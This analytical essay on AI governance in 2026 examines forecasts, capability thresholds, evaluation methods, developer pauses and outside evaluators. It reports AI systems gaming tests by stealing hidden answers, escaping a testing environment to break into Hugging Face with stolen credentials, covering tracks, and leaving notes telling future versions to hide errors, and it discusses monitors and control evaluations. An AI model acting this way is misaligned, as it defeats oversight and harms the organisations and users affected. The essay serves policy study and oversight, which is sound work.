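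In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts depend too much on benchmarks, and points to records of real work inside AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on METR's benchmark, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. The tasks differ, but those on the benchmark are still roughly ten times as long.

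The OpenAI figures also show fast growth. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. Naam's case is stronger when the agents must be more reliable. He finds that the length of task they complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A company that wants to leave AI to do research unattended needs that reliability, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt a date as early as 2027, but a weaker reason to expect 2050.

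Another doubt is how fast AI would progress once it can do research. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that even a superintelligence has to wait for experiments. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, succeeding with probability r, so its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. If one random pick in ten succeeds, a brilliant agent (β = 0.9) has a 0.91 chance and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) has a 0.19 chance. Each test takes both agents equally long, so the brilliant agent progresses less than five times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9 times, however rare good hypotheses become.

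This is a good argument against new physical technology appearing overnight. But it assumes a smarter agent can't design faster tests, and Luuk accepts that progress can be much faster where the work is purely digital. That exception covers cyberattacks and much of AI research.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose people can build superintelligence now, with a probability r0 of losing everything, or wait until safety research has cut the probability to r1. Waiting also has a cost, since people go without new medicines and other benefits in the meantime. Let c be that cost as a share of the future's value. If a good future is worth 1, going ahead is worth 1 − r0 on average, and waiting is better when

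(1 − r1)(1 − c) > 1 − r0.

If waiting reduces the value of a good outcome by 3% but cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, it is worth 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, compared with 0.90 for going ahead now. If it instead cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, it is worth 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9603, compared with 0.98 for going ahead. People who agree that delay would halve the risk and lose 3% of the value can therefore still disagree about whether to wait if their estimates of the initial risk differ.

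Rearranging the formula gives the highest cost worth paying, (r0 − r1)/(1 − r1).

| Risk if people go ahead | Risk if they wait | Highest cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.38% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The loss from delaying AI depends heavily on whose future counts. For someone who cares about all future generations, the loss from a ten-year delay might be a tiny fraction of 1%, and waiting could be worthwhile even if the risk is only as high as the superforecasters estimate. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would count everyone who dies during those ten years of a disease that AI might have cured, and could easily put the loss at several per cent.

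The formula also assumes that a single decision-maker can make everybody wait. If only careful developers stop, r1 may be higher than r0, because a careless one reaches advanced AI first. Unused chips could also raise r1 above r0 if they allow a sudden leap when the wait ends. The formula leaves out wars over enforcement and the danger that a government abuses its new powers. It also leaves out a benefit of waiting, which is that people might learn that the risk was never serious or that a longer delay is necessary.

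A 2024 analysis ranks strategies according to how hard alignment is and how much time remains. It compares cooperative development under national and international rules, a government-backed race for a decisive lead, and a global moratorium. The first is closest to verified graduated rules, and the last to prohibition.

| Time until AI can replace any remote worker | Alignment fairly easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
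| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation with much stronger oversight | Moratorium |
| Less than 5 years | Race for a lead | Race or moratorium | Moratorium |

If very little time is left, the analysis leans towards a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy, because governments would also have to cope with misuse and conflict. Ordinary regulation has time to develop under FRI's dates, which fall in or near the top row, but not under the AI Futures dates, which fall in the bottom row.

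These rankings are judgements, and they assume that the reader has no initial preference among the strategies and thinks each is possible. According to the analysis, a moratorium is the hardest to bring about. This is a problem for prohibitionists, because their policy looks most necessary when governments have the least time to negotiate it. Cooperation is the easiest strategy to switch away from later, which favours starting there and preparing to stop, provided somebody can tell when stopping has become necessary.

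### One model, three measurements

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the human completion time at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

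In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. The result depended on how METR scored cheating attempts.

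Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the duties apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range | Yes |

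All three treatments are defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But breaking into the test's hidden files also takes skill, which is a reason to count the attempt as a success. A regulator worried about loss of control should probably care more about that skill than about ordinary programming. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice but, as METR found, leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

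Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. Time horizons have doubled roughly every four months, so the choice of scoring method changes the result by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That was a reasonable judgement, but a company facing an expensive delay could contest it in court.

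A law could reduce the problem by fixing the scoring method in advance. It could also apply the duties unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the horizon is below 40 hours. Sol would be a borderline case even under METR's usual method, because the interval reaches 40 hours. Neither change would show that 40 hours is the right threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

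Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress raises the same difficulty. According to Infobae, METR thought the true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic's technical report for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on the company's benchmark index, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. But METR's range included values both below and above 2, so the data alone couldn't settle whether it had.

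### Other ways a test can mislead

Capability has no natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another.

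A ranking of models by capability may be enough to set a tier, because the rule can cover every model more capable than a named reference model. A rule that limits the pace of progress needs much more than a ranking, because officials have to say how far capabilities advanced in a year, and the measurements for that are weaker.

Results also depend on the software around the model. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The standard software is fairer for comparing models, but evaluators judging danger should use the best software available, since customers and anyone who steals the model will use it too. A legal threshold of 80% would mean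 very little unless the law specified which software to test with.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test they recognise is poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In an OpenAI training experiment, the measured rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate may have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

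METR saw signs of the problem in Sol, which reasoned about the environment evaluators had put it in. OpenAI also told METR of cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was still somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared such obvious faults. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer, because they might have learned to hide them. A regulator who rewarded developers for a fall in observed faults could therefore reward better concealment.

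Some tests are good but slow. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with AI help and others with only the internet. The group with AI did not complete the full set significantly more often. Such a trial gives far better evidence about real-world danger than a written quiz, but the results came out months after the models tested, when developers already had better ones. Waiting for a trial like this before every release would delay each model by most of a year, and a regulator unwilling to wait would have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests.

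The abilities that are hardest to score may matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests the same month, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. This is evidence that AI still lacks research judgement, but it came from human experts, who can't grade thousands of answers a day.

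### Can behaviour prove that a model has no hidden aims?

Better tests would fix some of these faults, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that one would remain. Laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Evaluators mostly observe what a model does, but a model that hides an aim throughout testing leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it.

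Behavioural tests are informative as long as deceptive models make mistakes. Suppose evaluators start with a 5% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim. If a model with such an aim would pass every test, their suspicion should stay at 5% however many tests it passes. If it would fail half of all tests, one pass cuts the suspicion to about 2.6%, and ten independent passes cut it to about 0.005%. Sol's clumsy cheating suggests that current deceptive models do make mistakes, but nobody can assume that a superintelligence would.

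Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to hidden properties of this kind. They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a particular capability, or to measure its bias and how reliably it handles unusual inputs. They praise AI Verify, a Singaporean testing programme, because many of its requirements are specific enough to test. Behavioural tests are also enough for most of the Heron example in the previous section, since evaluators can count how often a filter lets a weapons request through.

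To detect hidden aims, they want evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical detector for patterns in the model's internal activity, such as those associated with deception. In activation patching, researchers change parts of that activity to see which ones cause a behaviour. A third method is to compare the model before and after safety training. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

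Those figures are impressive, but a probe's alarms are less reliable when deception is rare. If 1,000 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 970 of them but also flag nearly 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Investigators can use probes to decide where to look, but a regulator could hardly block a model on a probe's alarm alone.

Some evaluators reply that safety cases don't have to offer absolute proof. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of probabilities, and could do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while frontier AI has no such limits yet.

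Others think methods for looking inside models are too immature, or would only replace one kind of false confidence with another. Seth and Sankarapu take this objection seriously and propose a voluntary trial in which an independent checker must reproduce all three kinds of evidence. They would publish failures as well as successes. Probes and smaller patching experiments could already run securely on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but full tests on the largest models are not yet practical. If the trial failed, Seth and Sankarapu would want governments to demand less ambitious claims from developers.

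Giving outsiders more access to a model would help, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the access developers grant voluntarily still yields mostly behavioural evidence. Even complete access to the weights wouldn't make the model's internal workings easy to interpret.

A more practical alternative is to assume that the model may be hostile and test whether the controls around it would contain it. Evaluators can attack the controls and count how often they succeed, without having to answer the unanswerable question of what the model's motives are. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to internal evidence, since controls limit the damage without showing what the model is like. The method also works only while the people and systems playing the attacker are at least as capable as the model. That may be true for the next few generations of models, but supporters of a ban deny that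 it would be true for superintelligence.

Their review of existing rules is less solid than their logical argument. They compared 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments but checked only four against the original texts. They say they would revise their view substantially if evaluators routinely caught models' hidden aims before release, without looking inside the models, over two or three years.

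### Computation, capability or harm

A legislator who accepts all this still has to attach duties to something. Each of the main candidates fails in a different way.

| Basis of the threshold | When officials can apply it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training starts | Treats harmless and dangerous models of the same size alike, and misses gains made after pre-training |
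| Measured capability | During or after training | Depends on scoring, surrounding software and the model's cooperation |
| Observed harm | After an accident or attack | Too late if the harm is irreversible |

Training computation is the easiest measure to apply but the least directly related to danger. A model's behavior can't change the number of operations used to train it, and officials don't have to decide what counts as cheating. However, the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000 because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and more efficient methods allow more capable models to be trained under the same cap.

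Capability is closer to what people fear. A positive result on a capability test is strong evidence, since a model that has broken into a well-defended system can do so. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the evaluators may have used poor software or the model may have held back. Laws could therefore move a model up a tier after a single convincing demonstration, but move it down only after several independent evaluations have failed to find the ability.

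Luuk suggests paying more attention to what a model can access than to how intelligent it is. In his simulations of digital work, a highly intelligent agent progressed 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one when nothing held it back, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow authorisation. A regulator can check whether a model has access to the internet, a laboratory or its own training code without first working out how to measure its intelligence. But the break-ins of 2026 showed that a model that can hack may give itself new permissions, so regulators still need capability tests alongside access rules.

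Observed harm is the hardest evidence to dismiss. Officials can rely on it for frequent, limited failures, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, where people can learn from early cases and compensate the victims. For loss of control, they would have to act on near misses instead, including break-ins that do little damage and attempts to conceal evidence.

A quiet period is much weaker evidence than an accident. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 82% in the first case and 99% in the second, so ten such years should lower their confidence in the 2% figure only from 50% to about 45%. A regime could sensibly tighten its rules after a serious incident, but a few years without one would be a poor reason to relax them.

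## Whether developers keep their own rules, and whether outsiders can tell

In 2026, officials often learned of near misses from the developer whose model had caused them. Developers were also the main source of information about their own restraint, because a company that announces a pause in training seldom offers proof that it has stopped. Judging whether developers keep their rules therefore depends on how much outsiders can see.

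### The record of 2026

| Month | Restraint | Failures and retreats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards |
| July | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses that its models entered outside organisations' systems during tests |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and holds back its largest run; Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | |
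| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic delays the early training of its next model by at least six weeks | California sues OpenAI over an alleged 80 incidents |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short of what its models required. It later dropped the promise, arguing that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so competition alone doesn't explain the timing. Less than nine months after the change, the company announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, the kind of situation the promise was meant for. Critics had predicted that developers would loosen rules shortly before the rules would constrain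 them. This case fits that prediction fairly well, though not perfectly, since Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

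The most serious loss of control came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that agents also communicated with one another without permission and tried to cover their tracks during that summer's incidents.

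Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which models had reached real systems. Of the affected organisations it could contact, two had noticed nothing. OpenAI disclosed a similar case from a test by Irregular, an outside firm, in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular found that a single faulty scenario had caused the incidents its customers made public. SC Media warns against treating all these incidents as the same kind of failure, because the model in Irregular's test treated the real website as part of the exercise, while the agents that reached Hugging Face had broken out of their test. The Irregular case also shows that using an outside tester can introduce new risks.

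In these incidents, developers wrongly judged that their safeguards were good enough, and the frameworks depend on that judgement. The incidents don't prove that any company broke a promise, because a developer can follow every step of its framework and still misjudge what its model will do.

The incidents also show how much outsiders depend on disclosure. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It has admitted to the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An organisation that hasn't noticed such activity has to wait for the developer to report it, and the developer largely decides how soon to do so. In the state's lawsuit, California's attorney general,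 Rob Bonta, alleges that the incidents reveal a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, a claim the company will be able to contest in court.

### What the pauses cost, and who could check them

OpenAI's August pause had two causes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). One was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and to that extent the company acted before any harm. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen and test its research environments. It reported significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the extra monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that an alert about a serious breach is false, and if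 they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A company that cared only about appearances could have chosen lighter burdens than these, although the figures come from OpenAI itself.

The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October, "just 11 days" after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its previous announcement would have thought that its most capable models were still on hold.

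Even the date of the incident is unclear. Counting back 11 days from the restart puts the start of the pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI kept training for 18 days before it stopped. The Press Trust of India had dated it to 20 September, which would mean the company stopped the same day. The two dates imply very different levels of care, and outsiders would need OpenAI's internal logs to tell which is right.

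OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of a developer showing restraint before customers were harmed. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company gave up the launch in a highly competitive market. Anyone can confirm that the model is not on sale, but only people inside OpenAI know how much staff use it.

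Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. This came a month after it disclosed its own breaches, so it was a response to harm. Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up, because training in less risky environments could continue. Its November delay differs in that no new accident forced it.

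These pauses are some evidence that safety policies can change what a company does. They are weak evidence about harder cases, such as holding back for long while a rival overtakes, which nobody has yet seen a developer do. OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the roughly four months that AI time horizons have been taking to double, and neither stopped all of its research. In each case, as with Astra's release, the company judged its own safeguards.

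Counting the entries on each side of the record would also mislead. Companies like to publicise a pause and have reasons to delay disclosing a breach, which makes the record look better than it should. On the other hand, Anthropic found its three cases because it searched 141,000 test runs for them. A developer with no reported incidents may have good controls or may not have looked for incidents.

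### Scores from outside

An independent panel can at least judge every company by the same standard. The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

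Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The panel called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

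The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the panel could not consider the Hugging Face attack or any of that summer's pauses. The panel also had to assume that official company reports were true, because the institute cannot check them, so a company that writes good documents but ignores them could still do well.

The institute has a stake in the result, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed its 2025 Statement. This indicator can't have mattered much, because it is one of ten in one of the six areas and, with equal weights, would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade. Moving from the lowest mark to the highest on it would add about 0.07 points, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Removing the existential safety area would raise Anthropic to about 2.9, close to a B, and leave the top three in the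 same order.

The choice of judges probably matters more. The institute picked the panel, which includes David Krueger, who started a well-known public statement on AI risk. A judge who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will grade a vague plan for controlling it more harshly than one who thinks the danger is remote. The ranking of the leading companies is therefore more trustworthy than their grades.

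Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company releases models that anyone can download and modify. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which a company that gives away its weights can hardly do. The indicator may be an unfair measure of Mistral's effort, but people can strip the safeguards from its models. Z.ai also releases open models and completed the survey, so the objection doesn't explain why Mistral left it unanswered.

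### Why evaluators want to be inside

Evaluators who test models directly learn more than a panel that reads company documents, but they have usually worked from outside and on the company's terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June through OpenAI's programming interface and under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that evaluators can learn much from their results beyond the specific settings they test.

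Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive people, argues that tests of a finished model can come too late. By then the model may be able to deceive and to recognise a test, so a good result proves little. An assessor who can examine the training run doesn't have to rely on the model's final performance. For example, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A test of the final model might catch it hiding an error, but probably wouldn't reveal when the behaviour began or what had rewarded it. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends standard rules for outside access because models increasingly recognise tests.

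Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can learn. But it argues that detecting a model that schemes against its developers takes a separate skill, which a company doesn't need to build good products. One outside team could develop that skill and use it at several companies. It could also read confidential material and publish only its conclusion, giving the developer credibility without revealing its secrets. This depends on many developers taking part, because one company could not sustain many outside evaluators.

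The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. Few evaluators would disagree, but there is a dispute over how much they may see and what they may tell the public.

### Three arrangements

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators work inside the companies under three sets of terms. The last column of the table shows the terms of Apollo's agreement, one of four that OpenAI signed on 16 November.

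| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Two, one from each organisation | Six | Six |
| Time | 21 July to 11 August | In place by 15 October | Four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Data, code and models needed to test agreed claims; employees whom OpenAI has approved |
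| Publication | A broad summary; the full 61-page report went only to OpenAI | Its own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed | Limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design; METR may describe and dispute them | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

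The pilot at OpenAI began a little over a week after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring and security. Two people found them in three weeks, which is good evidence that outsiders can find things a developer has missed, and a reason to suspect that more remained to be found. The public waited ten weeks for the evaluators' summary, which was published on 22 October. OpenAI says it has since repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs when they published the summary, and the public still has no independent confirmation that they work.

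Anthropic's agreement with METR is the most generous of the three. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's staff have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment. METR can also publish without approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also describes, and this right is probably even more valuable than the access. If Anthropic removes a passage, METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified, which readers of the pilot's summary were not told.

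METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up for outside assessors. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Specialists in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Requiring consent may be sensible for reviews involving pathogens, but it means that readers can infer very little about who controlled the result from the phrase "independent assessment" alone.

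Money can also weaken independence. Earlier in October Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer it assesses. Their concern is reasonable, because a critical report could cost Accenture far more than its evaluation fee. Anthropic has said that the standards for funding aren't settled, and it was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

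### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, so the November agreements are a fairly direct test of whether a developer keeps its promises.

The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether demanding tests elicit this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities there. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again. Transluce, a research non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training.

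Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

The restrictions on conversation drew the most criticism. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it by other means. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't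 be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read employees' messages on Slack.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and Apollo can say so publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also has a fair reason for caution, because an evaluator could carry its secrets to a competitor. METR, for example, now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI.

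Even so, the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The assessors can speak only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages, so they don't have an employee's access. OpenAI can't easily argue that broader access was impractical, since Anthropic had given METR much more a month earlier. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessment, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes them, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. The November terms will look like a cautious start if the next phase opens up access to staff and messages; otherwise, OpenAI will have replaced a clear promise with a weaker one in about two months.

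### Can six people audit a laboratory?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after METR arrived at Anthropic. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Krell says those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He adds that six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up. He would rather have the arrangement than not, but wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models improve.

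Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they may not need to if they can choose what to read. Suppose a developer hides ten bad decisions among thousands, and assessors examine a random one in 20. The chance that they find at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In the toy game from the first section, with a penalty of 5, any chance of detection above 20% made care the better choice. But if the developer sets a scope that excludes all ten decisions, the chance is zero however many people it lets in. By this reasoning, the approved list at OpenAI is a bigger weakness than the size of Apollo's team.

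Evaluators could also estimate how many flaws they are missing by having two teams search the same area separately. Say one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 12, with 4 in common. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are 12 / 0.4 = 30 in total. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. The true number would be higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. OpenAI's assessors mostly examine separate subjects, which covers more ground but makes this check impossible. METR's planned return to the monitoring system comes closest to such a check.

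Others in the security industry were more enthusiastic than Krell. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and argued that developers should want the scrutiny because models going rogue are a business risk. That risk would give companies a reason to keep inviting evaluators after public attention fades. It would give them less reason to let evaluators publish their findings, because a company can fix a fault privately and avoid embarrassment.

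### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether that is safe. Around the start of October, the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes the real reason was his warning that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

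Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to the company's safety bodies, the three warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, its research leaders say that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They describe a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter discusses, but decline to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also say they have never fired anyone for raising concerns, and they agree with the letter about monitoring. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers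 after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the three say they never received it. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator, especially if the rule is broad and the work involves explaining an accident. OpenAI could let an independent lawyer read the investigation and report whether it supports the dismissals, without making the details public.

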